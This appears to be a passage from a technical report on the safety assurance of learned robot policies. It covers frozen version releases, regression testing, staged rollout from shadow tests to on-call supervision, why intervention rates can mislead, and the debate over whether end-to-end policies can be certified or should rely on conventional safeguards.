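Each round of retraining on expert corrections produces a new policy. It may handle the corrected situation better and an unrelated one worse, because the same network weights control both. Developers can keep learning without changing an approved robot in use if they separate training from release:

1. All robots run a frozen version, in which the policy, the gate's thresholds, the failure detector and the fallback stay fixed.
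2. The robots record expert corrections, and engineers use them to retrain a copy of the policy.
3. Engineers run regression tests, which check whether the copy has become worse at anything the old version could do.
4. The developer releases the copy as a new frozen version and keeps the old one ready in case it has to switch back.

Regression tests limit how often a developer can release a new version. Suppose engineers have a list of 50 dangerous situations. If the new policy fails 10% of the time in one of them, the engineers need to test that situation 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Testing all 50 this way takes 1,450 attempts. At three minutes per attempt, one robot would need three days of nonstop work. For the same chance of catching a 1% failure rate, it would need almost 15,000 attempts, which would take about a month.

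The tests have to include the failure detector, even if nobody has changed it. Detectors such as SAFE use features inside the policy's network, and retraining the policy can change what those features represent. Engineers should also keep some test situations out of the training data. Otherwise, the policy may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer in other situations.

### Releasing a new version in stages

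A developer can first use a new version under close supervision and reduce the supervision as evidence accumulates. The table shows one possible plan.

| Stage | Supervision | What to check before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow test | The old version drives while the new one only proposes actions | Where the two versions differ, and which is right |
| Full watching | One expert watches each robot | Whether the robot called before the expert had to act |
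| Shared watching | One expert watches several robots | How long calls wait when they overlap |
| On call | Experts respond only to calls | Accidents, near misses and a random sample of runs without calls |

A shadow test is safe because the new version never controls the motors. For the same reason, the test can't show how the new version's errors would build up, since the old version's actions determine which states the robot reaches.

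While experts watch the robot full time, the developer can test its calls for help before anyone depends on them. Suppose experts take over 100 times, and the robot called for help first in only 70 of those cases. The experts may have prevented every accident, but the other 30 cases show that the robot isn't ready to work with an expert who is only on call. An accident-free record at this stage is therefore not enough to justify moving to the next stage.

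### Why the intervention rate can mislead

Companies often report how rarely people have to help their robots. This intervention rate is useful for planning staffing, but it can fall while the robots become more dangerous. Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 10,000 runs and a failure detector calls an expert in 190 of them. After retraining, the policy fails in 150 of 10,000 runs, but the old detector works less well on the new policy and catches only 75 of the failures. If there are no false alarms, the intervention rate has dropped from 1.9% to 0.75%, while the number of failures without a call to an expert has risen from 10 to 75.

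The rate also depends on what the company counts. Ko reports that 99% of Baemin's robot deliveries needed no human intervention. 전 (2026), in *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*, reports that more than 99% of the distance was driven without human help. Robots with these two rates could need help on very different numbers of deliveries. Suppose robots make 100 deliveries of one kilometre each. If 1% of deliveries need help, an operator intervenes in one delivery. If 1% of the distance needs help, and an operator helps for 20 metres at a time, there are 50 interventions, which could affect half of the deliveries.

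A safety case should instead count accidents and near misses, including those in runs where the robot never called for help. The robot's log contains only the problems it detected, but reviewers can check a random sample of recordings to find some of the cases where it should have called and didn't.

### Can anyone assure an end-to-end policy?

An end-to-end policy turns camera images directly into motor commands, without separate steps for recognizing people or planning a path. Engineers disagree about whether evidence can ever show that such a policy is safe, or whether they should rely entirely on conventional safeguards around it.

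The argument for safeguards is that engineers can check them. A method like AMLAS needs safety requirements for the learned component. An engineer can require an object detector to find 99.9% of pedestrians within 10 metres and check its answers against labeled images. An end-to-end policy may have no output that means "pedestrian", and several different actions may be correct in the same situation. The engineer can still test the policy's behavior, but severe injuries may be too rare to measure directly, and retraining makes much of the evidence out of date. A force limit or a fence still protects people after the policy is retrained. Agia also seeks reliability through mechanisms around a learned policy, although some of those mechanisms are themselves learned models that need testing.

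The argument for assuring the policy itself is that physical limits don't separate harmful actions from useful ones. A surgical robot needs enough force to cut the right tissue, and the same force can cut an artery. A robot that hands a patient the wrong medicine may stay within every limit on force, speed and distance. A safeguard can also cause an accident by stopping the robot in the wrong place. Doctors already rely on trial results to prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, and a frozen policy, like a drug, stays the same after the trial. Engineers can also use a method Agia describes to trace a policy's successes and failures to the demonstrations that most influenced them. This can reveal bad training data before it causes another failure.

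The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a robot can meet a new situation every day, and a small change in lighting may affect thousands of robots at once. For rare and severe harm, the case for conventional safeguards is currently stronger wherever the robot can still do its job with them in place. A slow, light delivery robot with an independent stop function can be reasonably safe even if its policy is mediocre. In surgery, such safeguards leave too much danger, so the manufacturer also needs evidence about the policy, and the surgeon should approve each irreversible step. That evidence can't yet justify removing the surgeon, but it can support a narrow claim, such as that one frozen version of the policy rarely makes a wrong cut in one type of operation with a surgeon present.
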